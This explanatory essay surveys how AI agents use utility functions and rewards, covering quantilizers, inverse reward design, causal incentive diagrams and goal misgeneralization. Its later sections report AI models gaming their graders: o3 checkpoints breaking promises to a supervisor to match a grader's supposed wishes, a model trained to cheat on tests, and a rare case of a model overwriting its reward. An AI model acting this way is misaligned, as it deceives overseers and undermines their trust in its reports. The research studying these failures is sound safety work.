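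Splitting the reward can nevertheless help people find some errors in the calculation. Juozapaitis and colleagues describe an agent in a small grid world that stood next to a treasure and kept walking into a wall. One step up would have collected the treasure and ended the run. The agent used an earlier learning method called HRA, which estimates each type of reward as if the agent will later pursue only that type. After hitting the wall, the agent could still go for the treasure, worth 15, or for some gold, worth 10, and HRA counted both. Walking into the wall therefore appeared to be worth about 25, while stepping up was worth 15. The agent never collected either reward, because walking into the wall looked just as good at the next step.

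Researchers who understood the method found the mistake by looking at the separate estimates. But anyone who took those estimates at face value would have wrongly concluded that the agent walked into the wall because it was going to get the gold. Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this problem by updating every estimate according to the action that the agent as a whole would take next. They prove that these estimates converge to the correct ones when the agent stores a separate value for each state and action.

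*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested reward bars on 124 people without training in AI, who watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Some saw bars for the different types of reward, some saw maps of what the agent was paying attention to, and others saw both or neither. Only the group that saw both gave significantly better descriptions of how the agent worked than the group that saw neither. In the researchers' longer 2020 account, people who saw both found the combination mentally demanding and sometimes predicted the agent's next action worse than every other group. So an explanation can improve people's general understanding of an agent without helping them predict what it will do.

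Researchers still use these methods, often together with other methods. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts ten works that explain an action by the rewards the agent expects and sixteen that explain it by the states the agent expects to reach.

### Comparing a plan with its alternatives

Units of reward mean little to most people. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) therefore explains plans in ordinary units such as minutes and collisions. It also compares whole plans instead of single actions. Its example is a delivery robot whose cost function is a weighted sum of travel time, collisions and intrusions into private areas.

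The robot presents its plan along with up to three alternatives. To find each alternative, the program picks an attribute and searches for a plan that does noticeably better on that attribute while doing as well as possible on the others. It ignores dominated plans. If no plan does better on the attribute, the robot reports that its own plan is already the best on it. Otherwise, it states what the alternative would gain and lose, and says that the gain isn't worth the loss.

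For instance, the robot might reject a route that is 5 minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions would be 0.4 higher. Its cost function therefore treats one collision as worse than a 12.5-minute delay. If it also rejects a route that takes 20 minutes longer and has 0.5 fewer expected collisions, it must treat a collision as less bad than a 40-minute delay. From a few such comparisons, a user can estimate the weights and decide whether they agree with them.

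Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether people could use these explanations to spot a robot with the wrong weights. They gave 99 online participants a price for each attribute, such as $1 per second, and asked whether the robot's plan was the best at those prices. Each participant judged three plans. In half of the scenarios, the robot had planned with different prices. Everyone saw the plan on a map, along with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, but only 50 participants saw the comparisons with other plans.

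The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. The statistical model that Sukkerd and colleagues fitted implies these chances of a correct answer for a typical participant and question:

| | Without comparisons | With comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot used the participant's prices | 68% | 89% |
| Robot used different prices | 44% | 75% |

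Without the comparisons, people did slightly worse than guessing when the robot had the wrong weights. They were about as confident then as when its weights were right. The explanations made people more accurate and raised their confidence by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4.

This is good evidence that an explanation can help people notice a specification error. Much of the benefit came from the comparisons, because participants no longer had to find a better route themselves. If an alternative saved 5 minutes but added 0.4 collisions, somebody who valued time at $1 per second and a collision at $500 could calculate that the robot should have taken it, because the time saved was worth $300 and the added collisions cost only $200.

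Real users seldom know so exactly what price they put on each attribute. The experiment also tested only errors in the weights, since the robot's cost function included all three attributes that participants had to consider. If a user cared about noise as well, none of the comparisons would include it. Participants judged plans they could already see, so the results don't show whether the explanations would have helped them predict the robot's route through another building.

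### Accurate explanations of bad decisions

An accurate explanation of a utility function can make a flaw in it harder to see. For example, the UK's Transplant Benefit Score leaves out years beyond a five-year cap. If an explanation gave only the gain credited to each patient, an older patient could seem the obvious choice, and the reader would not learn that later years were left out.

Explanations also repeat an agent's mistaken beliefs. A chart of rewards for VentAI, the ventilator program, would have a single bar, because its reward depends only on survival. To judge whether an estimate of +96 was realistic, a doctor would need to know how many similar patients had received the recommended settings and what happened to them, which the chart would not show.

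*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes measuring an explanation by how much it improves people's decisions. Researchers first calculate how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from the explanation, and how much it could add to what people already know. They then compare these amounts with the improvement in people's actual decisions. The paper applies the method to two earlier experiments in which AI helped people classify texts. When people judged whether a text was positive or negative, most types of explanation had almost nothing to add to their own judgments, which researchers could have calculated before recruiting anyone.

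An ideal reasoner who had the whole MDP could work out any explanation of this kind without help. Such explanations help people by saving them calculation and directing their attention to the right trade-off. An explanation can therefore be popular without improving anyone's decisions. Langlotz and colleagues had suggested that their explanations might be "more persuasive and acceptable to clinicians", but doctors can also find bad advice persuasive.

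*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* provides some evidence that people can trust a system more without making more accurate decisions. In this experiment, 22 clinicians diagnosed lung diseases with help from a conversational AI system that explained its advice in several formats. The format significantly affected how much the clinicians trusted the system and how hard they found the work, but not how often their diagnoses were correct. They trusted highlighted text the most, and 36% chose it as their favorite format, more than chose any other. With so few clinicians, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on accuracy, and the explanations weren't about rewards.

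## Which methods find or tolerate a wrong utility before the agent acts?

A planner can explain a choice only after making it, but developers can look for mistakes in the utility function earlier. They can simulate the agent and adjust its costs, as the ACAS X team did, or check whether its reward ranks a sample of runs the way a person would. Other methods make the agent less dependent on the exact utility function, or use a diagram to work out what the agent might try to influence.

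### Keeping a range of weights

Suppose an agent weights two attributes by w and 1 − w, and its user has said only that w is between 0.4 and 0.7. Option A is worth 10w, option B is worth 10(1 − w), and option C is always worth 6. An option's regret at a given w is how much less it is worth than the best option at that w.

| | w = 0.4 | w = 0.7 | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | worth 4, regret 2 | worth 7, regret 0 | 2 |
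| B | worth 6, regret 0 | worth 3, regret 4 | 4 |
| C | worth 6, regret 0 | worth 6, regret 1 | 1 |

The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is C. In general, the largest regret of an option x is

max over u and x′ of [ u(x′) − u(x) ]

where u runs over every utility function the user might have and x′ over every available option.

The agent can then ask questions to narrow the range. If it asks whether w is above 0.55 and the user says no, C is certainly the best option. If the user says yes, A's largest regret falls to 0.5 while C's stays at 1, so the agent switches to A. It can find the best option without knowing w exactly by asking whether w is above 0.6.

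Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, tested this on a car-rental problem with about 62 billion possible combinations of features. Before any questions, the recommended car's utility could have been up to 18% lower than the best car's. After 80 questions the possible gap was under 2%, and after 160 it was almost zero. The most successful strategies asked only about features that mattered to the current decision. A strategy that always asked about the most uncertain number did poorly, partly because it asked about cars that didn't exist.

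Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied the rule to whole policies. In random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards, their program found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average, and usually had a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. When it finished, the ranges of possible rewards still had 68% of their original total width. In a larger problem, allocating computing resources between two servers, it asked about only 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action. So an agent can act almost optimally for a user while most of its reward function is still unknown.

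Exact calculation is practical only for small MDPs, so Regan and Boutilier used an approximation for the larger problem. In both papers, simulated users answered every question accurately. Real users would have to answer questions like those in a standard gamble, and the biases in their answers could exclude the correct weight from the range. If the correct w is 0.2, B is worth 8 and C loses 2, twice the supposed maximum loss. The car-rental study's questions about single numbers would not reveal this error, because Boutilier and colleagues chose them so that no answer could contradict an earlier one.

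Critics also object that minimax regret is too cautious and that adding an option the agent doesn't choose can change its decision. Suppose a fourth option, D, is worth nothing at w = 0.4 and 9 at w = 0.7, rising evenly in between. C's largest regret rises to 3, A's stays at 2 and D's is 6, so adding D makes the agent switch from C to A. Boutilier and colleagues reply to the first objection that a few questions usually reduce the regret so much that the agent loses little by being cautious. They prefer minimax regret to averaging over possible utility functions because it guarantees a maximum loss and because reasonable probabilities for people's utility functions are hard to obtain.

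### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Inverse reward design needs no questions, because it starts from a reward function that a designer has already written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind. If r is the correct reward, the probability that the designer writes r̃ is proportional to

exp(β · V)

where V is how well, by the standard of r, an agent that follows r̃ would do in those situations. A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible r.

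Suppose a designer tests a robot on dirt paths and grass, and writes a reward that makes it avoid the grass. The table gives invented values for the robot's trips, with β set to 1.

| Correct reward | Trip if the robot avoids grass | Trip if it ignores grass | Chance the designer writes "avoid grass" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalizes grass | 8 | 5 | 95% |
| Doesn't penalize grass | 7 | 8 | 27% |

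If the two possibilities were equally likely at first, the designer's choice raises the probability that grass is bad to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.27), or 78%.

Now the robot comes across lava. Its stated reward has no penalty for lava, but the test ground had no lava, so a reward with a huge lava penalty would have produced the same behavior there. The missing penalty is therefore no evidence that lava is safe, and reading the reward doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava.

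A robot that is uncertain about its reward may still cross the lava, though. Suppose a route across the lava is worth 8 if lava is harmless and −92 if it isn't, and a detour is worth 6. If the robot thinks there is a 1% chance that lava is dangerous, crossing is worth 7 on average, so a robot that maximizes the average will cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot sample plausible rewards and plan for the worst of them.

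"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in simulation. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of each test map was lava. In the easier version, the robot's sensors could identify lava. In the harder version, the sensors gave only 50 numerical readings for each square, and the researchers fitted the stated reward to examples of dirt, grass and the target. A robot that took this reward literally gave lava an arbitrary score and often drove into it. The robot that used inverse reward design entered lava much less often in both versions. Both robots did worse when a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the program sometimes mistook lava for the target. The other robot had a harder inference to make, because it had to use a reward based on the raw readings to explain behavior planned from the classified squares.

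The same caution makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They expected that robots would need to ask their designers follow-up questions, an idea that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops. That method still needs an initial probability for each possible correct reward, and the original method can't be expected to work unless one of the possibilities is close to the correct reward. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) studies the related problem of rewards that the available evidence can't fully determine.

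A more basic difficulty is that designers make mistakes even in the situations they have in mind. No people wrote rewards in the lava experiment, but in the hunger-and-thirst game described earlier, one trained participant wrote a reward whose best policy was to stand by the water and drink forever. An agent that trusted this designer would take endless drinking as evidence of what the designer wanted. Inverse reward design can correct specification errors that appear in new situations, but it can infer the wrong reward if the designer made errors in the original ones.

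### Hard constraints

Designers can also keep a doubtful utility function and limit the actions the agent may take to maximize it. The town's budget agent spent all 100 units on parks because its function was 0.51x + 0.49y. If the council requires at least 30 units for libraries, the agent spends 70 on parks and 30 on libraries. By the correct utility function, √x + √y, this is worth 13.8, compared with 10 without the rule and 14.1 for the best division. The rule removes most of the loss without correcting the utility function. It is also easy to predict that the agent will spend exactly 30 on libraries.

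In an MDP, designers can maximize expected reward while capping the expected total of an unwanted quantity, such as the number of false alarms. If the agent can meet the cap, this is usually equivalent to penalizing that quantity with whatever weight keeps the agent within the cap. Designers choose a cap they can accept, and the solver finds the weight.

A constraint works only for outcomes that somebody has thought to list. If it limits a probability, it also depends on the agent's model. An agent that underestimates the chance of an accident can exceed a limit on that chance while calculating that it is within the limit. An absolute rule also applies even when an exception would be better, as with the ban on second reversals in ACAS X.

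### Choosing from the better options at random

A quantilizer limits optimization without requiring a list of specific harms to avoid. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it as a safer alternative to a maximizer, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. It starts from a base distribution, such as the plans people would ordinarily make and how often they would make them. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks these plans by expected utility under the stated utility function, then picks one at random from the top 10%, in proportion to how often people would make each plan.

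With a fraction q instead of 0.1, no plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For any cost c that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

where D(a) is the base probability of plan a and Q(a) is the quantilizer's. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of ordinary behavior, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

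Suppose ordinary plans have stated utilities spread evenly from 0 to 10. One plan in 100,000 has a stated utility of 30 but causes 1,000 units of harm that the utility function leaves out.

| Agent | Average stated utility | Chance of the harmful plan | Expected harm | Utility minus harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitates people | 5.0 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 5.0 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 9.5 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.4 |
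| 0.01-quantilizer | 10.0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 9.0 |
| Maximizer | 30 | Certain | 1,000 | −970 |

Quantilizers can limit the damage from all three causes of surprise because their bound holds whether the designers left out an attribute, failed to foresee an optimum or gave the agent wrong probabilities.

But ordinary behavior has to be safe, and designers have to describe it accurately. Repeated decisions also weaken the bound. Suppose a disaster takes three unusual steps in a row, each of which people take 1% of the time, so they cause it once in a million attempts. An agent that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1 might take each one 10% of the time and cause the disaster once in a thousand attempts, or 1,000 times as often. Designers can avoid this by quantilizing whole policies instead of single steps. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm for doing this in MDPs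 and shows that the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that quantilizers give the best possible guarantee if the omitted part of the utility has an upper limit. Without that limit, some ordinary plans might have large hidden benefits that offset the hidden harm of others. Choosing only plans with high stated utility could then keep the harm and lose the benefits.

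Carey also trained quantilizers on recordings of people doing three simulated tasks with faulty rewards. One task rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent that maximized this reward fell over. The quantilizers outperformed the maximizer on all three tasks but did somewhat worse than plain imitation on two, including a pinball game, the only task where Taylor's guarantee applied. Even there, the guarantee didn't strictly cover the quantilizers, because they had only a sample of human behavior and imitated it imperfectly.

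Many developers of language models use a softer limit, a penalty that grows as the model's behavior departs from a base policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes this penalty as closely related to quantilization, but argues that even with a moderate departure, the agent can find policies with a high stated reward and a low correct one. The usual penalty, KL divergence, averages the logarithm of how much more likely each choice has become. In the table above, picking the harmful plan every time would have a penalty of ln(100,000), or 11.5. An agent that maximizes stated utility minus this penalty will almost always pick the harmful plan, because that plan leaves it with 18.5, while the best it can do with ordinary plans is about 7.7.

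*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses the general solution for such an agent in its proofs. This solution multiplies each policy's base probability by e^(λf), where f is the stated score and a larger λ means a weaker penalty, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A high enough score can make a policy likely however rare it was, whereas a quantilizer never multiplies a probability by more than 1/q. The 2024 paper proposes that the agent ask for help when it is unsure what the trusted policy would do.

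### Reading incentives from a diagram

Designers can also look for unforeseen optima before anyone has chosen the numbers. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, do this with causal influence diagrams, which are influence diagrams whose arrows all stand for causes. Their main example is a program that chooses posts for a user and scores clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks:

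posts → opinions → clicks

Whatever the numbers are, the agent can gain by influencing a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that variable to its utility. If there is such a path, some set of numbers would give the agent a reason to influence the variable. Here the path runs through opinions, so the program may gain by changing them.

Suppose the program chooses one post, after which the user sees ten more.

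| First post | Clicks on it | Clicks on the next ten | Total | Total if opinions hadn't changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 0.30 | 3.0 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| Polarizing | 0.28 | 4.0 | 4.28 | 3.28 |

The program picks the polarizing post because it makes later clicks more likely, even though the user is less likely to click on the post itself. Everitt and colleagues suggest scoring the program on the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The posts still affect the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the score. The score is now 3.30 for the balanced post and 3.28 for the polarizing one, so the program picks the balanced post.

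This redesign removes the incentive to change the user's opinions but doesn't prevent the change. If the user had a 0.33 chance of clicking on the polarizing post, the redesigned program would choose it, and the user's opinions would shift as a side effect. The separate model also has to predict what the user would click if their opinions hadn't shifted. If the designers train it on users whose opinions earlier posts have already changed, its predictions may reflect that change.

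A similar test shows what information an agent will use. In another example from the paper, a university's program predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race influences which high school a student attends, which affects their education and, in turn, their grades. Gender affects none of these. The designers first delete the arrow from gender to the prediction, because knowing gender can't improve the prediction. A path still leads from race through the high school to the prediction, so the best predictions may depend on race even though the program never sees it. Hiding the high school removes the path, but the program could still predict grades better if it later got data that revealed an applicant's race.

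Everitt and colleagues prove that, for agents that make a single decision, these tests find every incentive the diagram's structure permits and rule out the rest. (Choosing a policy for an MDP can count as a single decision.) But the arrows don't show how strong an incentive is. Designers also have to know what causes what, because the tests can miss an incentive if the diagram leaves out an arrow.

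### An attribute nobody thought of

In the bus example, the analyst forgot that the user cared about quiet. Route A is slightly faster than route B and costs the same, but it is much noisier. Minimax regret doesn't help, because route A has zero regret for every positive pair of weights on speed and economy. The program would recommend it without asking the user any questions. A constraint or a causal diagram wouldn't help either, because nobody would have thought to include noise in it.

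Inverse reward design could help if the agent had a noise sensor and all the buses in the original situations were quiet. The agent would then have no evidence about whether noise mattered, so it might avoid noise. If it could observe only timetables and fares, it would take route A.

Quantilizers protect people only from harms that are rare in ordinary behavior. If people take a noisy bus on 1 trip in 1,000, a 0.1-quantilizer takes one on at most 1 trip in 100. If people take one on 1 trip in 5, the bound allows the quantilizer to take one on every trip.

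| Method | Cause of surprise it addresses | Can it help with an omitted attribute? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimax regret | Specification errors in the weights | No |
| Inverse reward design | Specification errors that matter only in new situations | Only if the agent can detect the attribute and it was absent or constant before |
| Hard constraints | Specification errors and unforeseen optima that involve a listed outcome | No |
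| Quantilizers | All three, by limiting the damage | Only if ordinary behavior rarely does the harm |
| Causal influence diagrams | Unforeseen optima | No |

Someone has to notice when a utility function omits a common harm, such as noise from a bus. The prompts that helped people list more objectives in Bond, Carlson and Keeney's experiments are an easy way to start, and analysts can use them before building any of these agents.

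## What changes when the agent is trained and not programmed to maximize a utility?

Someone who notices that the bus program's utility function omits noise can add a weight for quiet, and the program can choose route B the next time it compares the two routes. Suppose the designers had instead trained a neural network to pick routes, using the old function as its reward. They could add quiet to the reward, but the network would keep choosing route A until they retrained it, and even then it might not learn what they intended.

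### Where the reward goes

A planner calculates its decisions from its utility function. In training, the reward has a different job. Policy gradient methods, a common family of training methods, adjust the network after each action:

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s, G is the total reward that followed, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Actions that led to high rewards become more likely in similar situations. After training, the developers can delete the reward function without changing the network's behavior.

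Suppose an agent chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A planner stores a 1 for the left lever and a 0 for the right, and it switches levers as soon as someone swaps the two numbers. A network that has learned to press left 99% of the time may contain no such numbers. If the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps pressing left. Even if training continues, at first it will press the right lever only about once in 100 presses, so it has few rewards to learn from.

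The lookup table in ACAS X doesn't contain the costs it was computed from either. But its developers could compute a new table from new costs, and the method guaranteed that the table was the best one for their model and grid. Training a network gives no such guarantee, least of all for situations that didn't come up in training.

### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed how a correct reward can produce the wrong goal. They trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 and nothing else earned a reward. In training, it was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.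 (It missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so it hadn't ignored the coin completely.)

Of the three causes, a solver error comes closest, with training as the solver. Training produced a policy that worked on the training levels, where running right and getting the coin were the same thing, so raising the reward from 10 to 100 would not have separated them. This was not a specification error, because the reward matched exactly what the researchers wanted, or an unforeseen optimum, because running past the coin earned nothing.

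When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent pursued the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

The agent even contained something that looked like a utility function, a second network called the critic, which the training method used to estimate how much reward would follow from each situation. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images and found that they were much higher near the end of the level, but a visible coin made no discernible difference. The estimates were highest for positions next to the wall, so someone using them to predict the agent's behavior would have expected it to stop there. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable,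 and the agent ran straight through all 114 times.

### Is reward the trained agent's target?

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against expecting trained agents to pursue reward. Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The reward strengthens whatever computations led to the action, which were probably about trash. If the robot later realizes it could press the button itself, it has no reason to do so. It can also predict that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of collecting trash.

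One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as trash in the can or, in CoinRun, reaching the right-hand wall. He applies this argument to policy gradient methods but not to AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes reward by definition.

But a training method that does no planning can still produce a network that plans. If a network receives its past rewards as input, and the lever that gives a reward keeps changing during training, the network can learn to switch levers after a few unrewarded presses. It then responds to changes in reward without further training. Language models give another reason for doubt, because their training text describes rewards and graders before anyone trains them with rewards. In a later essay, TurnTrout concedes this point and withdraws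 the argument that reward-seeking thoughts would come too late in training to take hold.

The strongest evidence against the 2022 argument comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents that reversed these preferences. They then gave the models a coding task that the models could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often the models broke the promise.

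| | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that had only learned to finish tasks would have broken the promise about equally often in both cases. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend when the documents concerned only coding style, although its strength varied between tests. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests. Its choices shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

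These results don't contradict everything Turner wrote. The later essay distinguishes between exploiting a badly specified task and trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model did the latter in only 8 of 33,000 trials, and the o3 experiment didn't test for it. But the late version of o3 followed what it took to be the grader's wishes, keeping or breaking its promises depending on what it had read about the grader, so knowing the actual reward function would not have been enough to predict its behavior.

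### Utilities inferred from choices

If nobody wrote a utility function for a language model to use, researchers can still try to infer one from its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

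where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, and σ is 0.5 for both, the model should choose the better one 92% of the time.

The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, where a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, which is far better than chance but leaves many wrong predictions.

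The best-known finding was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparisons between countries with a neutral option added, and GPT-4o consistently valued the lives equally. A ratio of ten to one suggests a strong preference, which should not vanish when the model is allowed to call two options equal, though GPT-4o may have slight leanings that appear only when it must choose.

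A single utility function may also be the wrong thing to fit. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven models on four tasks and found that a mixture of several rankings often explained the models' inconsistencies better than a single utility function did. Suppose a model ranks three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each a third of the time. It then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. No single set of average utilities can produce that cycle, even though each ranking is consistent.

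The problem remains when a model is asked for amounts instead of choices. If it would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, developed tests of this kind and concluded that a single utility function can't faithfully summarize the answers. According to *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), predicting a model's choices also requires assumptions about how far ahead it plans, how much it discounts later consequences and how often it just repeats its last action.

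Even a utility function that predicts choices well may fail to predict other behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models. The utilities predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

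| Change to the prompt | How often the entry with the change won |
| --- | --- |
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| An added appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The models could evidently write better when asked, and they wrote worse for a harmful cause, so they weren't ignoring the sponsor. But their own preferences had no detectable effect on how well they wrote, so their utilities failed to predict it, possibly because the models doubted that anyone would really fund the outcomes.

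### Giving a language model a utility function

Developers can also write a utility function into a model's instructions. *Echoing* (2025) gave its agents a private utility function and instructed them to maximize their score. Such a function is explicit in the sense that people can read it, but no program searches for its maximum. The model reads the function in its prompt and then produces text.

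*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models decide whether to accept paid contracts that they might fail to complete. It found that they acted roughly rationally, given their own estimates of success. Suppose success earns 1 and failure costs 1. A model that maximizes expected profit should accept whenever it thinks its chance of success is above 50%. If it estimates 70% when the real chance is 40%, it will accept and lose 0.2 on average. The error would be in its estimate of success, so someone who knew only the payoffs could not predict it.

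Models did worse when they had to learn from repeated choices. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) describes a task with two options, A and B. Half the time A paid 6 and B paid nothing, and the other half B paid 9 and A paid nothing, so the average payoff was 3 for A and 4.5 for B. People slowly learned to choose B, as did one version of Gemini, but the other models kept choosing each option about half the time. In tasks with rare events, models departed from the best choice even more than people did. The models were from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

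A model may also have preferences about risk before anyone gives it a utility function. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimates such preferences for several models. The method relies on the fact that a model that must answer with a single token picks option i with probability

P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the score it computes for that option's label. The scores therefore work like utilities. The estimates show that the models generally wanted a higher average payoff in return for more risk. If that preference persists when a model's instructions tell it to maximize expected profit, the model could turn down risky contracts that the written function favors.

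Longer tasks leave more room for a gap between what a model has worked out and what it does. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models moving through grid worlds described in text, and found that the models often represented their situation and the value of their options more reliably than their actions suggested. As with the critic in CoinRun, an agent may not act on the right values even when they can be found inside it.

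### Planners that learn their world model

The computer scientist Yann LeCun wants learned systems to plan with an explicit objective. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a design with six modules, including a world model, a cost and an actor that proposes actions. In simplified form, the agent looks for the actions a₁, a₂, … that minimize

Σ C(sₜ), where sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

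Here f is the learned world model, which predicts the next state, and C is the cost. The agent uses C whenever it plans, so changing C can change its behavior without retraining f. In his slides, LeCun (2024) calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, launched in January 2026 (Built In, *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong*) and raised $1.03 billion, according to IBM. In slides from April, LeCun (2026) says the company's agents plan with a world model, but he presents the complete architecture, with its safety guardrails, as a long-term vision. Much of the current research is on the world model. French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1* describes one project that makes such models more expressive and another, LeWorldModel, that makes them easier to train.

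A learned world model makes even a hand-written penalty harder to interpret. The predicted state may be a list of a thousand numbers, none of which means "wet floor". Designers who want a penalty of 10 for a wet floor must first train a detector to recognize one from those numbers, and the penalty then applies to whatever the detector identifies as a wet floor. The dialogue systems had the same problem when a learned program classified which calls were successes.

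The world model may also leave out what the designers want to penalize. According to a company statement in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), the company's models ignore unpredictable details of sensor data. This makes prediction easier. But suppose a kitchen robot's model ignores splashes because it can't predict them. A careful pour and a careless one then lead to the same predicted state, so a penalty for splashes can't affect the robot's choice between them.

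Parts of the cost may be learned too. LeCun's 2022 design combines fixed costs with a trainable critic that estimates future costs, because the agent can't plan far enough ahead to add them all up. People could read the fixed costs, but the critic might have learned to estimate something else, as the critic in CoinRun did. An agent that planned with the CoinRun critic would have headed for the wall and stayed there.

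Better planning can make such errors worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the gap between a learned reward and the true one grew predictably as optimization became stronger. A planner with a learned cost could have the same problem if its designers gave it more time to search, even if they left the hand-written part of the cost unchanged.
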